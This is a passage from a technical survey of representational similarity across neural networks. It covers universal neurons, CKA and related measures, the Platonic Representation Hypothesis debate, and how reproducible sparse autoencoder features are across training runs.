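Universal neurons were unusual in other ways. They were mostly silent, with occasional strong activations, as one would expect of neurons that detect a single feature. Gurnee and colleagues could sort many of them into families:

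- Unigram neurons respond to a particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, there was also a neuron that responded most to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens beginning with it.
- Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one, for example when it contains a comma.
- Position neurons respond to how far into the text a token is.
- Syntax neurons respond to grammatical properties such as negation or plurals.
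- Semantic neurons respond to topics or contexts, such as medical writing or places in Japan.

Gurnee and colleagues also studied how neurons affect the output. Some neurons raise the probability of a coherent set of tokens, and others lower the probability of such a set, such as tokens containing an opening parenthesis. In all five seeds of GPT-2 medium, promoting neurons became common after the midpoint of the network, and suppressing neurons outnumbered them near the end. One neuron in the last layer hardly affected which token ranked highest but made the prediction less certain. Its output enlarged the vector that LayerNorm rescales, which shrank the differences between the tokens' scores. Fixing its activation at higher values raised the uncertainty, as predicted. They found a similar neuron in GPT-2 small. These roles recur as patterns in the weights, which is a looser similarity than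 a neuron-for-neuron match.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* followed five seeds of GPT-2 small through training. With the same threshold, the share of universal neurons was 4.7% at 100,000 steps, 5.6% at 200,000 and 5.7% at 300,000. These figures aren't directly comparable with Gurnee and colleagues' 4.2%, because this study counted matches for each pair of models instead of averaging over four. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and over 90% in the last two layers. Most of these neurons had already formed by the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training.

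The study also set neurons' outputs to zero. Doing this to the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, especially in the first layer, while doing it to "all non-universal neurons" had little effect. If that were literally true, GPT-2 would hardly need about 94% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. The paper also calls the non-universal neurons a control group without giving its size, so the comparison needs repeating with equal numbers before concluding that universal neurons account for most of the neurons' effect on predictions.

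### Larger models

Gurnee and colleagues wondered whether the lower share in GPT-2 medium meant that universality declines with size. Their data were ambiguous, since Pythia-160M is close to GPT-2 small in size but also had a lower share. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, using language models of up to about 30 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, and vision models of up to 5 billion. To compare language models with different tokenizers, they averaged activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both tokenizers share.

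The number of mutual nearest neighbours grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a language model with 2 million neurons has about ten times as many matches as one with 40,000, but they make up about a fifth as large a share of its neurons. Untrained networks produced few matches and didn't show this trend, and shuffling one model's inputs left only 20 to 100 pairs. But the method sets no minimum correlation, so it counts some weak pairs that Gurnee and colleagues would have rejected.

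Dravid and colleagues explain the trend by superposition. They rank features by importance, which they assume falls as $r^{-\beta}$ with rank $r$, for some $\beta > 1$. Let $s_r$ be the strength of feature $r$ in the neuron that represents it best, relative to everything else mixed into that neuron. A network with $N$ neurons then chooses the $s_r$ to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

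where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up an already clean feature brings little further benefit. At the optimum, a little more of the budget must be worth the same for every feature that receives any, so $r^{-\beta}/(1+s_r)$ is equal for all of them. This gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

up to a cutoff rank $r_0$, and zero beyond it. Spending the whole budget makes $r_0$ grow as $N^{1/\beta}$. If a feature yields a match whenever $s_r$ exceeds some fixed level, the number of matches grows at the same rate. With $\beta = 2$, a network needs four times as many neurons to have twice as many matches.

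Since $\beta$ is adjustable, the model can fit any exponent below one, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for it. A better test is its prediction that matched neurons become more specialized as networks grow, while the rest keep responding to a mix of things. In larger Pythia networks, the matched neurons concentrated their effects on fewer tokens, and the others did not. In larger vision networks, another AI model classified a larger share of the matched neurons, and a smaller share of the rest, as responding to one coherent thing.

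Some matched neurons are very selective. Dravid and colleagues used one from Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages. It scored 0.98 on F1, which combines precision and completeness and has a maximum of 1. An unmatched neuron that also fired on JavaScript scored 0.09, slightly above the 0.06 of a random selection. They chose both neurons for the demonstration, so these scores may not be typical.

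### Why neuron axes might be special

Activation functions that act on each coordinate separately, and training algorithms such as Adam, can make the neuron axes different from other directions in activation space. Under the conditions of Yamins and Nayebi's theorem, neurons that are in use must match across networks.

However, a neuron's axis can be special within each network without representing the same features in both. When features outnumber neurons, each network has to mix features within neurons, and two networks may mix them differently.

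The evidence falls between these positions. Khosla and Williams report that the responses of single neurons recur above chance in both artificial and biological networks, even in deep layers. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) cites a later study by Khosla and colleagues, in which vision networks, hearing networks and sensory areas of the brain aligned better along their own axes than along randomly rotated ones. The 2026 paper finds that the axes of language models also carry information that a rotation-invariant comparison misses, but that they align less well than they would under the best rotation. Some shortfall is expected, because the options for the best rotation include leaving the axes unchanged. The comparison with random rotations is more informative, and it shows that neurons are not arbitrary directions.

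### What the low share means

Gurnee and colleagues favour reading the GPT-2 results as a sign that individual neurons are the wrong unit for understanding most of a network's behaviour. The results could also mean that separately trained networks have little in common.

A neuron-by-neuron search could find almost no matches between two networks that represent exactly the same features. Suppose the features are independent and every neuron mixes four of them in equal strength. A neuron in one network and a neuron in the other that share one of their four features then have a correlation of only 0.25. Even a neuron that represents a single feature would have a correlation of only 0.5 with a neuron that mixes it with three others.

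The two readings also predict different results when the comparison allows more transformations. If the networks had little in common, a rotation fitted between them would also fail on new inputs. McCann's rotations between Pythia seeds worked well, and *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports more alignment between SAE latents than between neurons. Both results favour the "wrong unit" reading, though neither rules out that some features exist in only one network. Li and colleagues' unmatched neurons could represent either such features or shared ones in a different mixture, and correlations between single neurons can't distinguish the two.

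The share also depends heavily on the threshold. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 doubled the final share to 11.3%, and raising it to 0.6 cut the share to 2.4%. At any of these thresholds, someone who had labelled every neuron in one GPT-2 model could reuse only a small minority of the labels on a model trained from another seed, and would first have to find the matching neurons.

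## Matching subspaces and geometry up to rotation

Two networks with few matching neurons can still hold the same information or arrange their inputs in the same way. Researchers test for this by comparing whole layers. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the activation matrices of two layers on the same $N$ inputs, with each neuron's average subtracted.

Two layers span the same subspace if every neuron in each is a linear combination of the neurons in the other. A linear probe on one layer can then read anything that a linear probe on the other can read.

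The layers have the same geometry if all distances and angles between inputs agree, apart from one overall scale. These distances and angles are determined by the inner products between pairs of inputs, which form the $N \times N$ matrix $XX^{\top}$, so the condition is $XX^{\top} = c\,YY^{\top}$ for some positive $c$. For layers of equal width, this holds exactly when a rotation and a rescaling turn $X$ into $Y$. Layers with the same geometry also have the same subspace, but the converse does not always hold.

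### Four measures

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator equals the inner product of $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$, so CKA is the cosine similarity between the two networks' tables of inner products. It is 1 if the geometries agree and 0 if no neuron in one layer correlates with any neuron in the other.

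Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) compares two layers in two steps. It first discards each layer's low-variance directions, usually keeping enough directions to explain 99% of the variance. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) then finds the pair of directions, one from each layer, along which activations are most correlated. It repeats this search, requiring each new pair to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of the correlations $\rho_i$ over all $d$ pairs, $\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\rho_i$.

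Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It measures the distance between the representations of every pair of inputs in each of two networks, then correlates the two sets of distances. With a rank correlation, only the order of the distances matters. Lan and colleagues apply both RSA and SVCCA to SAE latents instead of neurons.

Procrustes distance is the error that remains after the best rotation $Q$:

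$$d^2 = \min_{Q}\lVert Y - XQ\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. If $X^{\top}Y$ has the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, the best rotation is $Q = UV^{\top}$. This calculation also yields a map that can carry a steering vector from one network to the other, which the other scores do not provide.

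### A small example

Take four photographs: a large black dog, a small white dog, a large white cat and a small black cat. Species, size and colour are uncorrelated across them. Network A has one neuron for species, with values of ±2, and one for size, with values of ±1. Network B has the same species neuron, but its second neuron responds to colour:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 2 & -1\\ -2 & 1\\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 2 & -1\\ -2 & -1\\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

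Multiplying out gives

$$X^{\top}X = Y^{\top}Y = \begin{pmatrix}16 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y^{\top}X = \begin{pmatrix}16 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

so CKA is $16^2/(16^2+4^2) = 256/272 \approx 0.94$. Yet the networks share only one of their two features, and a probe for size that works perfectly in A would have nothing to read in B. The score is high because species has four times the variance of the other feature and CKA squares this, so species counts sixteen times as much.

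| Measure | Unaffected by | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform rescaling | 0.94 |
| SVCCA | Any invertible linear map, if the first step keeps the same directions | 0.5 |
| RSA with rank correlation | Rotation, uniform rescaling, any change that keeps the order of the distances | 0.5 |
| Squared Procrustes distance | Rotation; also uniform rescaling, if both layers first get the same total variance | 0.4, where 0 is a perfect match and 2 the worst |

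SVCCA's score depends on how much variance its first step keeps. If that step kept 80% instead of 99%, it would discard the second neuron of each network, and the score would be 1, the maximum.

### The case against allowing every linear map

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* made CKA a standard tool. The paper's practical objection to allowing every invertible linear map was that one always maps $X$ exactly onto $Y$ when the two layers have equal width and their activation vectors, the rows of $X$ and $Y$, are linearly independent. Adding rows to $X$ until it is square and invertible gives a matrix $\hat X$, and doing the same for $Y$ gives $\hat Y$. Then $A = \hat X^{-1}\hat Y$ is invertible and $XA = Y$. A measure that ignores invertible maps must therefore give all such layers of the same width the same score against any given third layer, so it cannot distinguish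 between them.

Canonical correlation scores become misleadingly high well before the number of neurons reaches the number of inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for chance scores, which implies that two unrelated layers of $p$ neurons each, compared on $N$ inputs, have an average squared canonical correlation of $p/(N-1)$. For 512 neurons and 1,025 inputs, this is 0.5.

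Kornblith and colleagues also tested the measures on ten small image classifiers trained from different seeds. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another was the one at the same depth. Linear CKA matched the layers correctly 99.3% of the time, while SVCCA did so at most 15.1% of the time. But all the measures did reasonably well on transformers. When the researchers compared the outputs of the attention and feed-forward sublayers, one version of CCA (95.3%) outperformed linear CKA (86.0%). CKA's large advantage may therefore be specific to networks like those image classifiers.

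The difference between the two measures lies in how they weight directions. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the principal components of the two layers, written as patterns of activity over the inputs, and let $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ be their variances. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

CCA with squared correlations uses the same sum as CKA, but with equal weights. Kornblith and colleagues consider CKA's weighting an advantage, because networks trained from different seeds agree mostly on their high-variance directions. In a layer of 64 neurons near the output, the shared subspace had only about ten dimensions, which is also the number of classes the networks distinguished. Two networks can therefore have a high CKA even if most dimensions of one have no close counterpart in the other.

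### An earlier search for shared subspaces

In 2018, Wang and colleagues used a stricter test for shared subspaces. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* summarizes the test as a search for a group of neurons in each network such that every neuron in either group was, within some tolerance, a linear combination of the neurons in the other. In intermediate layers, even the largest such groups were very small.

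Both this result and the high CKA scores can hold for the same pair of networks. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for species, size and colour in the example. If we rotate the neurons so that A's are $2a+b$ and $2a-b$, and B's are $2a+c$ and $2a-c$, CKA is still 0.94. But each neuron in A now contains some information about size, which no combination of B's neurons can reproduce, so with a strict tolerance Wang and colleagues' method would find no match. The two networks share the species direction $a$, but no group of neurons in either network spans exactly that direction. This problem comes from selecting whole neurons, which Li and colleagues' one-to-one matching also did.

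### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues (2024) extended the question to networks trained on different kinds of data. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from images or text. The name refers to Plato's view that we perceive shadows of ideal forms, since images and captions would similarly be shadows of the same world.

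*Representational Convergence is not One Thing* explains the theoretical argument. Contrastive training pushes the vectors of related items together and those of unrelated items apart. Under idealised conditions, the inner product of two items' vectors then approaches their pointwise mutual information plus a constant:

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle \approx \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)P(x_b)} + \text{const}.$$

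The logarithm measures how much more often the two items occur together than they would by chance. If each image has one caption and neither loses any information about the world, two images occur together exactly as often as their captions do. An ideal image model and an ideal text model would then have the same inner products, and so the same geometry. The assumption that no information is lost is a strong one, since most captions leave out much of what the picture shows.

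The main evidence comes from a looser measure than geometry. For each item $i$, Huh and colleagues found its $k$ nearest neighbours in each model, $\mathcal{N}_k^A(i)$ and $\mathcal{N}_k^B(i)$, and calculated the average overlap:

$$\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lvert\mathcal{N}_k^A(i)\cap\mathcal{N}_k^B(i)\big\rvert.$$

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and ten neighbours, and reported the best score over all pairs of layers. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the overlap was modest. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. They got a score of 0.135, meaning that on average 1.35 of the ten neighbours were the same, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance. They also point out that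 Huh and colleagues had found only a "weak trend" with CKA.

### Correcting for chance

Larger models have more and wider layers, both of which can raise a similarity score without any real similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) measured how much of the rise in similarity scores with model size is due to these effects.

The chance level of CKA depends on the effective number of dimensions of each layer, $D = (\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$. Shuffling the inputs to one network gives an expected CKA of $\sqrt{D_XD_Y}/(N-1)$. In the example with the four photographs, $D$ is $400/272 \approx 1.47$ for both networks, so the chance level is 0.49. Of the 24 ways to pair A's photographs with B's, a third give a CKA of at least 0.94, so the high score isn't statistically significant evidence that the two networks are related. For neighbour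 overlap, the chance level is $k/(N-1)$, however wide the layers are.

Taking the best of all layer pairs adds a second bias, because a deeper network has more chances to produce a high score. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the pairing of images and captions, repeated the whole procedure including the search for the best layers, and did this many times. If $\tau$ is the score that only about 5% of these shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

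$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that emphasises small distances showed no alignment after calibration. The researchers concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

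### Larger collections

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are about 1% of the collection. In a collection that small, the nearest available neighbour of a picture of a car may be any other vehicle. Koepke and colleagues therefore added up to 15 million items:

| Neighbours compared | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1% of the collection | 0.135 | roughly unchanged |

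(The fall from 0.135 to 0.001 in *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* compares a score for ten neighbours with a score for one.)

The low scores are still far above chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so an overlap of about 1% shows partial agreement rather than convergence. Their argument is supported by the overlap between two language models or two vision models, which was 35% to 62% in the large collections.

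With a million items and ten neighbours, stronger language models no longer agreed with DINOv2 more than weaker ones did. The trend returned when the neighbourhood was again 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues infer that the "local" agreement in Gröger and colleagues' results was coarse. They also tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 items. When they measured capability by scores on reasoning and knowledge tests, a line fitted to the original models predicted recent models' agreement with DINOv2 worse than a constant would have. The trend partly continued when they used two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction.

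In a further experiment on ImageNet, the result depended heavily on the measure. Vision and language models agreed 83–92% as much as two vision models did by CKA, but only 51–58% as much by RSA. Three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. When Koepke and colleagues kept only those three, RSA was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. The two networks in the photograph example also have high CKA and low RSA, for the same reason. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text explains only part of the gap.

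Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but differ in the details within them. One of their own results fits this poorly, because it shows that vision and language models agree about as well within ImageNet classes as between them, relative to pairs of vision models. Within classes, RSA between vision and language models was 77–85% of its value for two vision models. Between the average vectors of the classes, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models.

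### A reply to both critiques

Shi and colleagues argue that neither paper settles whether geometry converges. They traced the drop in CKA's trend partly to the order in which Gröger and colleagues did things: first taking the best layer pair, then calibrating. The threshold $\tau$ follows whichever layers have the most effective dimensions, and in some model families it grows faster than the score. For each of four families, Shi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between model size and CKA with vision models:

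| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families when the layer was fixed in advance, either in the middle of the network or at the end. But LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

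Another of their results casts doubt on the trends. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the correlation with model size went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So even the trend in neighbour overlap, which had survived calibration, reversed when the preprocessing changed, at least in this family.

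They point out, against Koepke and colleagues, that a larger collection with a fixed number of neighbours tests finer distinctions, so part of the fall comes from the change of scale. This is true, but the strong form of the hypothesis predicts agreement at every scale, so the point does little to defend it. They also found that the fall depends on the models. When they increased a collection from 256 to 16,384 images, the overlap at ten neighbours fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 between vision and language models, but barely declined for four pairs of Pythia-410M models with different seeds.

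Vision and language models disagree about which inputs are closer together, so the hypothesis can't be defended by saying that they differ only in how they scale distances. To test that defence, Shi and colleagues fitted an arbitrary increasing function from one model's squared distances to the other's. It explained almost nothing beyond what a straight line explained.

You and colleagues (2026) had offered different evidence for shared global structure, based on minimum spanning trees (each the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs). Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links common to two models' trees join an input to its nearest neighbour, so comparing trees mostly repeats the measurement of neighbour overlap with $k = 1$.

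There is therefore good evidence for coarse agreement between vision and language models, but not for fine agreement. Whether their geometries become more similar with scale is still an open question. The evidence is stronger for models of the same kind, and people most often want to move probes between such models. However, some of the closest matches were between models that differ only in seed or size.

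### Dependence on the inputs and on scale

The similarity score of two networks depends on the inputs used to compare them. The two networks in the example have a CKA of 0.94 on the four photographs. Their CKA would be 0 on a balanced collection of dogs whose size and colour vary independently, because species would no longer vary, and 1 on a collection where every large animal was black and every small one white. Someone who wants to reuse a deception probe, for example, should compare the networks on inputs where deception varies but the most obvious properties correlated with it do not.

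Similarities among the inputs can also raise CKA, even between untrained models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. A CKA of 0.8 between two trained models would therefore be poor evidence that training had made them alike.

Low scores can also be misleading. Multiplying network A's size neuron by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But the CKA between the original and altered layers is only 0.28, because species dominates the variance in the original layer and size dominates it in the altered one. CCA would give a perfect score. A low CKA with a high CCA suggests that two layers contain the same information at different strengths, provided there are many more inputs than neurons.

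### What a high score supports

If two layers have exactly the same geometry on a set of inputs, a rotation and a rescaling turn one layer's activation vectors into the other's. Every linear probe on the first layer then has a counterpart on the second with the same outputs. If the probes are trained with the usual penalty on squared weights, their predictions depend only on the labels and the inner products of the activations, so training on the same labels gives the same predictions from either layer once the scales match.

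With an imperfect score, these guarantees hold only for properties that account for much of the variance. In the photograph example, a probe for species transfers from A to B, but a probe for size does not. Many properties that matter for safety are probably rare or subtle and contribute little to the variance, so a CKA of 0.94 would not show that a probe for one of them has a counterpart in the other network. A direct test is to fit the rotation on some inputs and measure the probe's accuracy on others.

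CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance ignore rotations, so even a perfect score does not show which directions are features. Labels for individual directions need separate evidence.

The scores also measure only correlation, so a high-variance direction raises CKA even if no later layer uses it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related philosophical objection to the Platonic hypothesis, arguing that correlated activity doesn't establish what a state represents. A better account may have to look at how the system uses that state in a task.

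## Matching features found by dictionary learning

An SAE provides particular directions as candidate features, so researchers can compare networks one latent at a time instead of scoring the similarity of whole layers. Two networks are the same at this level if the latents of an SAE trained on one can be paired with latents that represent the same properties in an SAE trained on the other.

SAEs trained on the same layer of one model have decoder directions in the same coordinates, so researchers match their latents by the cosine similarity of these directions. Separately trained models have different coordinates, so cosine similarity between their directions means little. Researchers instead run both models on the same inputs and correlate the latents' activations, as they do with neurons.

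A latent may lack a match in another model only because the SAEs differ, as Lan and colleagues' check on Pythia-70m suggested. So the first question is how well two SAEs of the *same* model agree.

### Two SAEs for one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs of 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose then paired the two SAEs' latents one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder directions, which determine what activates a latent. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

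The SAEs trained on the Pythia layer shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Training more SAEs produced more matches, but slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Unrelated latents will hardly ever pass a cosine threshold of 0.7 (an angle of about 45°), because two random directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. The measured cosines also fell into two distinct groups, one high and one low.

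Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and then tested how well the description predicted which texts activate it. Shared latents scored higher on average, but one unmatched latent, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE would probably not have learned that the model distinguishes such citations.

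The overlap fell when the SAEs had more latents or more of them active at a time, and rose with longer training. TopK SAEs, which enforce sparsity by keeping only the $k$ largest activations for each token, agreed less than ReLU SAEs, which are trained with a penalty on the total activation. These differences may explain why earlier work on GPT-2, including *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), had found an overlap of more than 90%. According to Paulo and Belrose, the SAEs in that work were smaller ReLU SAEs.

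Shared starting weights may have inflated both the match between McCann's SAEs and a result from Balagansky and colleagues, who matched latents across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using the Gemma Scope SAEs. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same seed, and they suspect that the matching succeeded because of it.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

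Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on one layer of GPT-2 small. They copied single latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent had added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rose, the smaller SAE already represented the latent's information, so the reconstruction now included it twice. Latents mostly reduced the error if their highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, and mostly increased it if that similarity was above 0.7. This gives the usual threshold some independent support, although they chose 0.4 for two SAEs from Gemma Scope.

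Larger SAEs also divide up the same information differently. They can split one latent into several more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three latents in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Larger SAEs can also combine features into one latent. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn these six features and use two latents to describe a blue square. A larger one can learn all nine combinations and use a single "blue square" latent, which is sparser. When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, they found that a latent for Einstein was a combination of directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

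Two identical models could therefore appear to differ because one has a larger dictionary. For example, a "blue square" feature has no one-to-one counterpart in a dictionary with separate features for "blue" and "square". Applying the threshold doesn't reliably rule out a false match. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and equally strong in "blue square", its cosine similarity with each is 0.71, which is just high enough to count as a match for both.

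### How often a latent reappears

With only two SAEs, a missing match could be bad luck. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time, and saw a billion tokens in the same order. For each latent $i$ in one SAE, with decoder direction $e_i$, they calculated the fraction of the other 95 that contain a similar direction:

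$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i, e^{(k)}_j\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

This lets several latents match the same partner, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same results. The average of $\hat p_i$ was about 0.75. Many latents reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller, separate group reappeared in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears at least 95% of the time and unstable if it reappears at most 5% of the time.

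In the paper's tables, stable latents make up 45% to 52% of the dictionary in what looks like the same setting, and unstable ones make up 8% to 10%. The remaining 40% or so belong to neither group, and must reappear nearly two thirds of the time to produce an average of 0.75. Whether a second SAE contains a match for one of these latents depends partly on chance.

The type of SAE made a large difference:

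| SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary for several sparsity levels) | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 72% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62% |

More reproducible SAEs tended to reconstruct the activations less well. More training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. The share varied widely between models, from 0.5% at one layer of Gemma-2 2B to 47% for a large dictionary at one layer of Pythia-160M.

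Stable and unstable latents responded to different things. A language model described unstable ones mostly by spelling, for example "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". It more often described stable ones by phrases, grammatical roles or meanings, such as the phrase "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

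Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much each kind matters. They set $N$ randomly chosen stable latents to zero and, separately, $4N$ unstable ones, using more because unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). They measured how well the remaining latents reconstructed the activations, and how much worse GPT-2's predictions became when this reconstruction replaced the real activations. Removing the unstable latents had little effect on either measure, while removing a quarter as many stable ones did much more damage. The lower firing rate of unstable latents doesn't explain the difference, since $4N$ of them fire about 1.6 times as often in total as $N$ stable ones. Stable latents also have more very large activations, which might explain part of it.

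To select for stability, the researchers pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. Some latents drifted towards less reproducible directions during that training, which suggests that such directions help with reconstruction.

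### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

Although unstable latents rarely reappear individually, together they occupy much the same part of activation space in every SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the size of this part by its effective rank,

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big),$$

where $p_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of the matrix of decoder directions, divided by the sum of all of them. If the directions spread evenly over $r$ dimensions, the effective rank is $r$. For unstable latents it was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and for equally large sets of stable latents 80% to 81%. The main directions of one SAE's unstable latents also accounted for another's nearly as well as for its own.

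That overlap is less impressive because the subspace is so large. Its effective rank of 450 to 500 is more than half the dimension of the full space, so even unrelated sets of latents would overlap considerably. Better evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one SAE, which did almost as well on other SAEs. Its F1 score was between 0.67 and 0.73, depending on the definition of "unstable", whereas calling every latent unstable would score about 0.2.

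A small example shows how latents can disagree while their subspace agrees. Suppose one SAE has learned the three directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another has learned

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2), \qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2).$$

The second SAE's three latent directions are also orthogonal unit vectors. Every cosine between the two sets is either 0.67 or −0.33, so no latents match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space. The two SAEs would not reconstruct exactly the same points, because latent activations can't be negative. A label for one of the first SAE's latents would be wrong for every latent of the second, but a claim about what the whole subspace represents could hold for both.

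Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 known features, 80 had their own directions and 20 lay in a common plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. This fits the spark condition, because features in a plane have no unique description once two of them are active together. The researchers present this as one way instability can arise and don't claim that it explains every unstable latent in GPT-2.

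### Predicting stability from a single SAE

Training 96 SAEs takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of stability in a single SAE. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other SAEs. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one, so 0.5 is chance.

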